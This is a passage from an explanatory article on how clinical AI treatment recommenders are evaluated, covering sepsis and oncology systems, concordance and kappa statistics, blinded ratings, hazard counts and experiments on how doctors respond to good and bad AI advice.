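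However, the trials do not test the AI Clinician's individual advice. Suppose it correctly recommends less fluid for three patients in four and more for the fourth. Average fluid use would probably fall, and all four patients might benefit. A trial that gave less fluid to everyone would help three of them and harm the fourth, and could easily find no overall difference. ARISE FLUIDS found no clear differences between subgroups defined by age, sex, severity, lactate, earlier fluid or source of infection. This is some evidence against large hidden benefits, but these subgroups are far broader than the AI Clinician's 750 patient states.

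The settings also differed. Most patients joined the trials in emergency departments, and those in CLOVERS had already received about two litres of fluid, whereas the AI Clinician learned from up to 72 hours of data on each intensive-care patient. Doctors in the trials could give extra fluid or start vasopressors when a patient met certain criteria, and in CLOVERS they could also override the protocol. The trials therefore compared two general approaches that each left some room for bedside judgement.

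The two trials provide even less evidence about OVISS, because most patients who needed a vasopressor started with drugs other than vasopressin, and in ARISE FLUIDS similar shares of the two groups received vasopressin. Testing either system directly would require a trial that randomizes, for each patient, whether clinicians see its recommendations.

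## What clinicians' ratings and agreement can show

A trial can take years, so developers usually ask clinicians to judge a recommender's advice first. The clinicians work from past cases or written vignettes, and their answers do not affect anyone's treatment. Some studies count how often the software picks the treatment that doctors chose. In others, doctors rate treatment plans without knowing whether software or a colleague produced them. Researchers can also list dangerous decisions and count how often the software recommends one.

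### What a rate of agreement leaves open

Concordance is the share of cases in which the system's recommendation matches what clinicians chose or would choose. The system can improve on clinicians' decisions only where it disagrees with them, though developers often present high concordance as a sign of quality.

Suppose each of 100 patients has one best treatment, and doctors choose it for 80 of them. Software that agrees with the doctors in 80 cases could be right for all 100 if it chooses the best treatment in the 20 cases where they were wrong. It could also be right for only 60 if it repeats all 20 of their mistakes and makes 20 new ones.

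| Agreement with the doctors | Fewest patients for whom the software is right | Most patients for whom it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 80 |
| 95% | 75 | 85 |
| 80% | 60 | 100 |
| 60% | 40 | 80 |

High agreement limits how much better or worse the software can be than the doctors, but it cannot show that the software is better. Very low agreement is a bad sign if doctors are usually right. A patient often has several acceptable treatments, so some disagreements do not matter. To learn more, someone has to examine the cases where the software and the doctors differ.

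### Agreement that comes from one common treatment

Raw concordance is also easy to achieve when doctors nearly always choose the same treatment. Suppose doctors give 90 of 100 patients a standard antibiotic and the other 10 a reserve antibiotic. The software recommends each drug for the same number of patients as the doctors do, but not always for the same patients.

| | Software: standard | Software: reserve |
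|---|---|---|
| **Doctors: standard** | 84 | 6 |
| **Doctors: reserve** | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 patients. However, software that handed out 90 standard and 10 reserve recommendations at random would agree with the doctors in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of cases on average. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the software has filled:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

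A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values above 0.6 count as substantial agreement. Software that recommended the standard drug for everyone would have a higher raw concordance (90%) but a kappa of 0.

The low kappa reflects disagreement over the difficult decisions. The doctors, the software or both chose the reserve drug for 16 patients, but both chose it for only four of them. Kappa measures only agreement, so it cannot show which choice was right for the other 12. Basic kappa also counts every mismatch equally, whether the software picked a similar antibiotic or one to which the patient is allergic.

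### Watson for Oncology

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, and it went into commercial use in 2015. For each patient, it sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". In dozens of concordance studies, hospitals compared these lists with the decisions of their tumour boards, where surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on a plan.

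Concordance depended heavily on what counted as agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) had full data on 1,738 patients from seven studies. The board's choice was in Watson's "recommended" group for 55% of them and in "for consideration" for another 29%, so concordance was 55% if only the first group counted and 84% if both did. For a further 10%, the board chose a treatment that Watson advised against, and for the remaining 6%, the board's choice was not among Watson's options.

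A later review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026), covers 26 studies of the system and lists results that vary widely between countries and cancers.

| Patients | "Recommended" only | "For consideration" counted too |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, India (638) | 62% | 93% |
| Breast cancer, China (1,301) | 25% | 69% |
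| Metastatic breast cancer, China (102) | 18% | 28% |
| Lung cancer, China (310) | 35% | 85% |
| Colorectal cancer, South Korea (656) | 49% | 66% |
| Gastric cancer, South Korea (322) | 73% | 87% |

Wu and colleagues give an overall concordance range of 23.2% to 95.8%, though they also list 11.9% for 42 Chinese patients with gastric cancer. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports 78% concordance for the same cancer in Thailand.

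Some of this variation had little to do with the quality of the advice. In the Chinese study of metastatic breast cancer, about 40% of the mismatches arose because Watson recommended CDK4/6 inhibitors, a class of drugs not yet available in China. Other mismatches reflected faults in the advice. In South Korea, concordance in advanced colorectal cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after patients could be reimbursed for biologic drugs, as doctors adopted those drugs while Watson kept recommending older chemotherapy. In another Chinese study, clinicians attributed a third of the mismatches to Watson's departures from the American guidelines on which IBM had based it. A concordance rate alone does not show whether the software is out of date or the hospital cannot get the drug.

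A study's design can also raise the concordance figure. Somashekhar, Sepulveda and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, reported the Indian result of 93%. According to The Hospitalist, they compared Watson's advice in 2016 with decisions a tumour board had made over the previous three years, and the board then reviewed the mismatched cases again, blinded. Doctors sometimes change their minds when they reconsider a case, especially if new evidence has appeared since. Because the board reconsidered only mismatched cases, this could raise concordance but not lower it.

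Three of the Chinese studies found that patients lived longer when their treatment matched Watson's advice. In one, on gastric cancer, average survival was 30.0 months when treatment matched and 16.4 months when it didn't. Like the AI Clinician's dose-match curves, these comparisons don't separate the effect of treatment from differences between patients. Older and frailer patients often cannot tolerate the standard treatment, so their doctors choose something else, and these patients tend to die sooner anyway. Wu and colleagues suspect confounding in one of the two colorectal studies, because patients with advanced disease received matching treatment less often and had worse survival.

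In 2018 the news site STAT reported on slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented in the summer of 2017. According to Healthcare Dive, the slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example from Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018), the software recommended that a man with severe bleeding receive a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. The slides attributed the errors to training on a few hypothetical cases and the preferences of a few specialists, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. STAT reported no deaths from the advice.

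Norden also co-authored the Indian study, and its 93% concordance rate is compatible with what the slides described. The other 7% is about 45 patients, and a concordance rate doesn't measure how dangerous the advice for them was. If a few New York specialists shaped the recommendations, concordance at other hospitals partly measured how closely those hospitals' habits resembled the specialists' own.

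Studies of language models have similar problems and are usually much smaller. Wu and colleagues list one German study in which ChatGPT-3.5 agreed with a tumour board on 50% of 20 breast cancer cases, and another in which it agreed on 83% of 20. Newer models have since replaced ChatGPT-3.5, but 20 cases would be too few to evaluate them too. If a model agreed with the board on 18 of 20 cases (90%), the 95% confidence interval would be 68% to 99%.

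### An antibiotic adviser with 88% agreement

Gómez de la Torre, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning*, studied OneChoice, software that recommends antibiotics for patients with bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood). It uses a rapid genetic test of a blood culture, and a second version adds the results of slower laboratory tests. In a survey run from a laboratory in Lima, 65 specialists made 90 assessments of the advice. They agreed with it in 79 (87.8%), with a kappa of 0.76. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 49%, so, unlike in the invented example, one dominant drug does not explain the high agreement.

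More seriously, the doctors saw the advice along with the case. Kappa's correction for chance assumes that the two sides chose independently, but some doctors may have agreed because the advice persuaded them, or because accepting a reasonable suggestion is easier than proposing an alternative. A study can avoid this by having doctors write down their own choice before they see the advice. Gómez de la Torre and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have overstated their agreement. They also report treatment changes in 68.9% of cases, but these were hypothetical changes, taken from survey answers about past patients.

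Infectious disease specialists agreed with OneChoice's advice in only two of their six assessments, compared with 77 of 84 for everyone else. The paper interprets this as a sign that the software is most useful to doctors without specialist training. It could just as well mean that specialists found more flaws in the advice because they were better able to spot them. Six assessments are too few to settle the matter, since the 95% confidence interval for two out of six runs from 4% to 78%. Three of the paper's authors worked for Arkstone, which developed OneChoice.

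### Blinded ratings with real care as a comparison

Blinded reviewers cannot favour or mark down advice because software produced it. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026) had blinded reviewers judge real care as well as the software's output. They had trained a neural network on more than 500,000 visits by patients aged 65 and over to predict which diagnoses a clinician would record and which tests, scans and referrals the clinician would order. A second version was trained further on the visits of 25 clinicians whom colleagues rated highly as diagnosticians. Few of these outputs are treatments, but the same study design would work for a treatment recommender.

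Ten primary care clinicians each received 80 visits to review, and the team excluded one visit because of a data error. For each visit, a reviewer read the chart and saw a list of diagnoses and orders. The list came from the general model, the peer-trained model or the treating clinician, and the reviewer did not know which. Reviewers marked every item they disagreed with and added anything they thought was missing.

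| Median per visit | General model | Peer-trained model | Real care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses disputed or missing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Orders disputed or missing | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Orders on the list | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The team had decided in advance to call a model equivalent to real care if the two differed by less than one disputed or missing item per visit. Both models met this standard for diagnoses, averaging about 0.3 more such items than real care. Neither met it for orders, where they averaged 1.3 and 1.4 more. The margin was generous for diagnoses, because reviewers typically found only one such item in real care, so a model could have had nearly twice as many and still passed.

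Reviewers also disagreed with their colleagues. In a typical visit from the real-care group, they disputed or added about one diagnosis in four, even though the clinician who made the list had seen the patient. Without that group for comparison, readers might have blamed the software for disagreement that is normal among doctors.

The diagnoses were also easier to predict because the input included patients' earlier ones. When Streiffer and colleagues removed these, the model's average score for telling patients with a diagnosis from those without it fell from 0.896 to 0.651, where 0.5 is chance. Much of its success came from predicting that patients still had lasting conditions, such as diabetes, that were already in their records.

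According to the paper, the reviewers' ratings measure agreement with clinical judgement and cannot establish that a diagnosis is correct. Doctors often miss heart failure and depression in older people. A model that imitates doctors will tend to miss the same cases, and reviewers who tend to miss them too may not notice the error.

### The Clinician Turing Test

Some of the same researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have designed a study in which clinicians try to guess whether a treatment plan came from a person or from software. Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, call it a Clinician Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposed test of whether a person can tell a machine's answers from a human's. The software, AVA, advises on patients on ventilators who have sepsis and acute respiratory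 distress syndrome, a severe lung failure.

The team plans to recruit 350 intensive care clinicians from six American hospitals and show each of them nine written cases. Each case comes with a treatment plan, randomly chosen to be either AVA's or the one the patient received. AVA passes if clinicians do no better than guessing, within a set margin, at telling which kind of plan they were shown. The team expected results in 2026, but the PAIR Center, the Penn research group running the study, lists the project as still in progress.

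The protocol describes a pass as a strong early signal of safety and appropriateness, which seems too generous. A pass would make bizarre advice unlikely, which is useful to know before a trial. But software that reproduced doctors' common mistakes would also pass, and software that consistently improved on their care might fail. For example, if doctors often set ventilators to deliver larger breaths than guidelines advise, clinicians could easily identify software that always chose the recommended size. Clinicians' ratings of each plan's safety and appropriateness, which the study collects as a secondary measure, may prove more useful than their guesses about the plan's source.

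### Reviewers who have met the patient

Reviewers who work from a chart know only what someone wrote down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who have less training than doctors, saw each patient and drafted a care plan. A language model commented on the draft, and the health worker could then revise it. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient separately, provided the actual treatment and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

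The health workers reported that the model had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and they changed prescriptions for 54%. The clinic doctors saw much less benefit. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the error rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans lacking a needed drug fell slightly, by 2.5 points from 38%, but the number of tests the doctors considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

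Abaluck and colleagues then gave the plans for 59 of these patients to university doctors, who had the notes and test results but had never met the patients.

| Same 59 patients | Original plans with an error | Change after the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic doctors, who had examined the patients | 93% | −3.6 points (not significant) |
| University doctors, who read the notes | 63% | −15.8 points (significant) |

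The team had picked these 59 partly because the clinic doctors had rated the original plans as harmful or had seen a large difference between the two versions. The sample therefore can't show how often plans improve in general, but it does allow a comparison between the two groups of raters. They seem to have disagreed mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the university doctors valued the extra care more. The university doctors had more training and may have judged the long-term risks better. The clinic doctors had spoken to the patients and may have had good reason to doubt that more aggressive treatment would work.

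Laboratory results provide a partial check on both groups. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. After receiving the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more such tests for the other two conditions. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. These results support the clinic doctors' more sceptical view, but only for these conditions.

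Retrospective ratings are still the usual method. The 13% fall in treatment errors at Penda's clinics in Nairobi, for instance, is based on ratings by doctors who read the records afterwards. If a clinician never asked about a symptom, a reviewer reading the record cannot know that the patient had it.

The Nigerian study also found that doctors judged whichever plan they read first more harshly. For the first few weeks, a software error always showed them the original plan first, which would have made the model look better than it was, so Abaluck and colleagues left those weeks out of the ratings. The blinding was also imperfect. Doctors could identify the revised plan somewhat more often than chance, and they tended to favour the plan they believed the model had influenced, but adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

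### Plans that ask for more

The extra orders in Streiffer and colleagues' study and the extra tests in Nigeria fit a wider pattern. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) describes a study in *NEJM AI*. Researchers gave 20 general-purpose language models 200 notes from outpatient and emergency visits and compared each model's plan with the physician's. Other language models extracted the orders from both sets of plans, and the researchers priced those orders at 2026 Medicare rates.

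The models' plans cost $314 per visit on average, 3.2 times the physicians' $97, and the averages for individual models ranged from $209 to $599. Tests accounted for about half the difference. Physicians had ordered no tests in two thirds of the cases, and the models added tests in 45% to 79% of those cases, often routine blood panels. The models also recommended prescriptions and referrals two to five times as often as the physicians did. Instructions to keep costs down reduced the excess but did not eliminate it.

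The study measured cost but not benefit. Nearly a fifth of the models' plans included something that guidelines support but the physician had left out. The physicians may also have done less for reasons they did not write in the note, such as a recent normal result or a patient who looked well.

The wording of a rating form therefore matters. Reviewers tend to rate longer plans highly when they look mainly for omissions, and shorter plans highly when they look for waste. Streiffer and colleagues asked about both and added the answers together, which counts an unnecessary blood test the same as a missed diagnosis.

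### Counting dangerous recommendations

Reviewers can avoid some of these difficulties by agreeing in advance on decisions that are almost always wrong. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The team, which included some of the system's developers, used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards, which covered giving too little or too much fluid or vasopressor. They then counted how often doctors made these hazardous decisions, and how often the software recommended them, at 984,269 time points in MIMIC-III.

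| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Time points in this condition | Doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Mean arterial pressure and central venous pressure both low | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
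| Normal mean arterial pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

In 2019, critics showed that a rebuilt version of the system left one patient's low blood pressure untreated. Counting hazardous decisions can show how common such advice is. Doctors made one of the four hazardous decisions at 21,489 time points, or 2.2% of the total. The original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079, about 6.6% fewer. It did better than the doctors on three of the four hazards. The other, listed third in the table, was rare and showed no clear difference.

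Festor and colleagues then retrained the system, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a doctor in the data had made a hazardous decision. The new version's recommendations were hazardous at 18,929 time points, 12% fewer than the doctors' decisions. This is a modest gain for a system trained to avoid these decisions, and the team measured it on the training data. Recorded measurements and doses define each hazard, so a simple filter could have blocked every hazardous recommendation.

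Some of these decisions may not have deserved blocking. Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, which suggests that many did so deliberately. These patients tended to have lower SOFA scores and lower lactate, so doctors may have judged them well enough to wait. Others were probably dying and receiving only comfort care, although the team had tried to exclude such patients. Some patients with bleeding around the brain, by contrast, need unusually high blood pressure. The doctors' 2.2% therefore includes an unknown number of sound decisions, and the software's lower figure does not prove that the software was safer.

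The paper also reports estimated policy values of 99.5 for the original system, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If survival scores +100 and death −100, as in the original study, a value of 0 would mean that about half of the doctors' patients died, but fewer than a quarter did. The hazard counts are more informative because they describe what the software recommended, without depending on an estimate of what would have happened to the patients.

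A hazard list can catch advice like that in the Watson slides, such as giving a drug that causes bleeding to a patient who is already bleeding, but only if its writers thought to include the hazard. Festor and colleagues mention several dangers that their list left out, including giving large amounts of fluid quickly to patients with heart failure or fluid on the lungs.

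## Experiments on how advice changes clinicians' decisions

Ratings and hazard counts describe the advice itself, but clinicians can follow, reject or change that advice before treating a patient. Experiments with written cases or a patient mannequin test which of these they do. Because no real patient is involved, researchers can deliberately give doctors bad advice and count how many act on it.

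### Measuring the influence of advice

In the usual design, a doctor studies a case and chooses a treatment, sees the software's recommendation, and then decides again. If the treatment is a dose, researchers can calculate how far the doctor moved towards the advice:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose).

Suppose a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 ml and settles on 150 ml. The doctor has moved 50 ml of the 200 ml towards the recommendation, so the influence is 0.25. A doctor who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The score is undefined if the doctor had already chosen the recommended dose, and erratic if the two doses were close.

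Doctors who have just committed to an answer may also be reluctant to change it. Some researchers therefore show the same case to different doctors, some with advice and some without, and compare the groups. But they then don't know what each advised doctor would have done alone.

Clinicians can over-rely on a system by following its bad advice, or under-rely on it by rejecting its good advice. Researchers need to measure both, because a clinician who rejected all advice would never be misled but would also miss good advice. They also need to know what clinicians choose without advice, since some would have made the same mistake anyway.

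### How far advice moves doses

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested real recommendations from the AI Clinician on 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 past patients, the first four for practice. For some patients the doctors saw only the record. For others they also saw the doses that past doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with an explanation. The team compared the doses that doctors prescribed for the same patient after seeing different information.

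| Extra information | Average change in fluid (ml/h) | Average change in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Past doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes were statistically significant for the AI recommendations but not for the past doctors' doses. This does not prove that doctors trust software more than colleagues. The gap between 70 and 90 is small compared with the variation across cases, and past doctors' doses were probably closer to what the participants would have chosen anyway, so following them would have changed the prescriptions less. The averages also count increases and decreases alike, so chance variation between groups of doctors may account for part of each figure.

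Doctors' attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed its advice. Their doses became more uniform when the suggested dose was lower than they usually chose, and more varied when it was higher.

Clinicians can move a dose part of the way towards a recommendation for many reasons. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) explored these reasons in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* by asking 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer data and picked four patients for whom its advice differed from common practice. Each clinician treated one patient without advice and three with it.

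Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Two accepted at least part of it every time, and three either adopted it fully or dismissed it, depending on how sure they were of their own view. The other 12 "negotiated", for example by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, or by giving fluid first and keeping the vasopressor in reserve. Some found the software's doses odd, and one compared a recommendation of 75 ml over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

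Clinicians matched the full recommendation in about 42% of decisions with advice, compared with 33% without it. Their agreement with the choice that most senior doctors made unaided fell from 63% to 50%. Of the 36 advised decisions that differed from the senior doctors' choice, only six matched the software's recommendation, so the advice seems to have pushed some clinicians towards a third option. These differences were not statistically significant, and there was no agreed right answer for the four patients, so it is unknown whether the new choices were better.

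### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors catch dangerous advice in a more realistic setting. At Imperial College London, 38 intensive care doctors each saw six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a screen and chose again. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

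The researchers had invented the six recommendations. Four were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses of fluid, vasopressor or both. The first recommendation was always safe, to establish some trust.

Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones, so they would have let about 13 unsafe recommendations through and stopped about 44 safe ones. If requests for a senior colleague's opinion also count as catching the error, the share of unsafe recommendations caught rises to 92%.

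The paper's abstract compares this 92% with the 29% for safe advice, but the two figures do not measure the same thing. Doctors asked for a senior opinion in 36% of cases after safe advice, so the comparable figure for safe advice must be between 36% and 65%. They asked in 40% of cases before seeing any advice and in 57% after unsafe advice. Junior doctors asked far more often than senior ones, which suggests that a hospital relying on doctors to catch bad advice also needs senior staff available.

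Unsafe advice still had some effect on prescriptions. After seeing it, doctors changed the vasopressor dose by 0.08 µg/kg/min on average, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. But the unsafe doses were much further from what doctors had planned, and safe and unsafe advice had similar influence as a fraction of that distance. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for help.

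In one of the two unsafe cases, the "nurse" tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, agreed to let the unsafe treatment go ahead. That is too few to estimate how often this would happen on a ward, where doctors would know the nurse.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) found much less benefit from good advice. The researchers gave 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, 17 written cases of depression, 12 of them with advice. They wrote the advice themselves and made one recommendation in three wrong, for instance by suggesting venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

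Five experts had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's score was the experts' most common rating of the drug the clinician picked.

| Advice | Clinicians' average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |
| All advice together | 0.356 |
| Software alone | 0.667 |

Clinicians relied too much on wrong advice, which significantly lowered their scores, and too little on correct advice, which made no clear difference. Overall, they did no better with the software than without it, although following it every time would have nearly doubled their score.

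Even without advice, these clinicians' choices averaged below "fair". Jacobs and colleagues recruited them over two days through social media and personal contacts, and paid each a $20 gift card. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, about as often as someone picking at random from 24 drugs. They may have distrusted the software, but the low scores could also mean that some participants did not read the cases carefully. Careless answers would make the effects of both good and bad advice look smaller than they are.

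### Whether explanations help

The experiments on prescribing give little evidence that explanations help doctors spot bad recommendations by letting them check the reasoning, though developers often hope they will.

Nagendran and colleagues found that advice changed doctors' doses about as much with an explanation as without one. In the think-aloud study, Sivaraman and colleagues found that clinicians rated the advice as more useful and felt more confident when it came with an explanation, but didn't agree with it more often. Every clinician saw the advice without an explanation first, so growing familiarity could account for some of the higher ratings.

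The kind of explanation may be partly to blame. In both studies, doctors saw a list of the measurements that had led the software to place the patient in a particular group. Such a list explains why the software grouped two patients together, but not why more fluid would help either of them. Doctors also found some of the listed measurements medically implausible.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports data from the 19 doctors in the Imperial simulation for whom the eye-tracking glasses worked. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation, with no clear increase for any of the four explanations beside it, though a study this small could easily have missed a modest difference. The doctors also did not look back at the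 chart or monitor noticeably more after unsafe advice, so they seem to have rejected it because the dose looked wrong, without investigating why the software suggested it.

Asking doctors whether explanations help is a poor substitute for observing what they do. Their ratings of an explanation did not match how much they had looked at it in the eye-tracking study, or how closely they followed explained advice in the 2023 experiment.

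Explanations can also make bad advice more convincing. In the antidepressant study, clinicians scored lowest, at 0.262, when wrong advice came with a list of four features from the patient's history. This was significantly lower than their score without advice, but not clearly lower than the 0.298 they scored when wrong advice came without an explanation.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a clearer effect in a study of diagnosis, which collected 3,855 decisions from 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right 73% of the time, explanations raised accuracy overall by about 3.3 points. If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would do more harm than good once the AI was right less than about 44% of the time. It would be risky to apply these numbers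 to prescribing, but whether persuasive explanations help there probably also depends on how often the advice is right.

### A recommender that struggled with complex cases

Doctors need advice most in difficult cases, where software may also be least reliable. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with a different sepsis recommender. For each patient, the software finds the 100 most similar past cases and groups them by treatment. There are 12 possible treatments, which combine four ways of managing fluid with three levels of vasopressor use. The software recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among the similar cases.

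This method is open to confounding by indication. The death rates are also imprecise because 100 cases spread over 12 treatments average only about eight per treatment.

The team first estimated the policy's value in 6,928 past patients, using weighted importance sampling. They then looked separately at four overlapping groups of complex patients.

| Patients | Estimated value, software minus clinicians | 95% interval |
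|---|---|---|
| All (6,928) | +2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Very different treatments seemed reasonable (2,767) | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems (1,465) | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |
| Many treatments seemed reasonable (1,104) | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
| SOFA score of 10 or more (1,819) | +2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |

The scoring gave 15 points for survival and subtracted 15 for death, with small adjustments for changes in organ failure. If the overall gain came entirely from survival, it would mean roughly ten fewer deaths per 100 patients. An estimate that large deserves the same suspicion as the AI Clinician's.

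The software's advantage was significantly smaller when very different treatments seemed reasonable and when many results were abnormal. Severe illness alone made little difference. The software was not clearly worse than the clinicians in any of the complex groups, since every interval includes zero.

The team then wrote six complex patient cases and recruited 228 American critical care physicians, most of whom rated themselves experts in treating sepsis. Each doctor worked through four to six of the cases, choosing from 14 to 16 treatment plans for the next four hours. One randomly chosen case came without advice, and the others came with one of three kinds: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The researchers expected the less prescriptive kinds to protect doctors from bad advice by leaving more of the thinking to them.

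Before the experiment, five intensive care specialists rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). Each patient's highest-rated plans counted as optimal.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
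| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They scored 56.3%, compared with the 31.8% they would have scored by always following the software. Unaided doctors scored 47.1%, so 15.3 points of that 24.5-point difference would have existed without the advice. The remaining 9.2-point gain over unaided doctors was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

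The choice of outcome also affects how strong the results look. The team had registered a plan to compare ratings across the whole seven-point scale, then switched to the share of optimal choices because it is easier to interpret. In the registered analysis, the advantage of a recommended treatment over options to avoid was barely significant (p = 0.049, versus 0.002 after the switch). The odds of a higher rating with a recommended treatment were 1.22 times those without advice, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.67.

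### Improving on poor advice

Doctors made better choices with the advice even though it was usually not optimal. To find out why, Sivaraman and colleagues placed the treatments on a grid of fluid and vasopressor doses and checked where doctors' choices fell. Doctors chose the recommended plan in 26.8% of cases when they saw it and 8.0% when they did not. This increase was about as large for poor advice as for good, so some doctors were just following the software.

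Other doctors chose a plan one step away on the grid, such as the recommended fluid with a different level of vasopressor. The share choosing a neighbouring plan rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the advice was poor, though this increase could be due to chance, and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good. One of the six patients was a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia whose blood pressure was falling despite noradrenaline. Doctors who saw the recommendation for her were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a neighbouring plan, which was to add another vasopressor and withhold fluid.

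The team calls this "advice adaptation", and it resembles the negotiating in the think-aloud study. When the advice was poor, plans next to the recommended one were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. But this result depends on where the best plans happened to be on the grid for a handful of patients. If a recommendation pointed away from the best plan, moving one step towards the recommendation would make treatment worse. The team also added this analysis after collecting the data, so it needs repeating with other cases.

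The doctors' comments suggest another possible reason for the improvement. Seven doctors, five of whom had seen a single recommendation, wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. One felt "like someone else was watching over me". If advice works mainly by prompting a second look, a message asking doctors to reconsider might work as well, but no group in the experiment received one. The effect might also wear off once doctors got used to the prompt.

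The other formats also had problems. Some doctors were frustrated when conflicting options had similar predicted risks. Doctors mostly followed warnings against good plans, and their use of such plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Many said they would rather be told what to do than what to avoid.

The experiment does not show what happens in simpler cases. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that clinicians disliked AI intervening in straightforward decisions, and that they considered several of the cases straightforward even though the researchers had chosen them for their complexity.

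### A label that outcomes contradicted

Doctors did much worse in two experiments that required them to learn from results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 223 doctors to treat an invented disease with an invented drug. Each doctor saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

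The labels were meaningless. In one experiment the drug helped both groups equally, and in the other it helped nobody.

| | Drug works (105 doctors) | Drug does nothing (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with / without the drug | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness in "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
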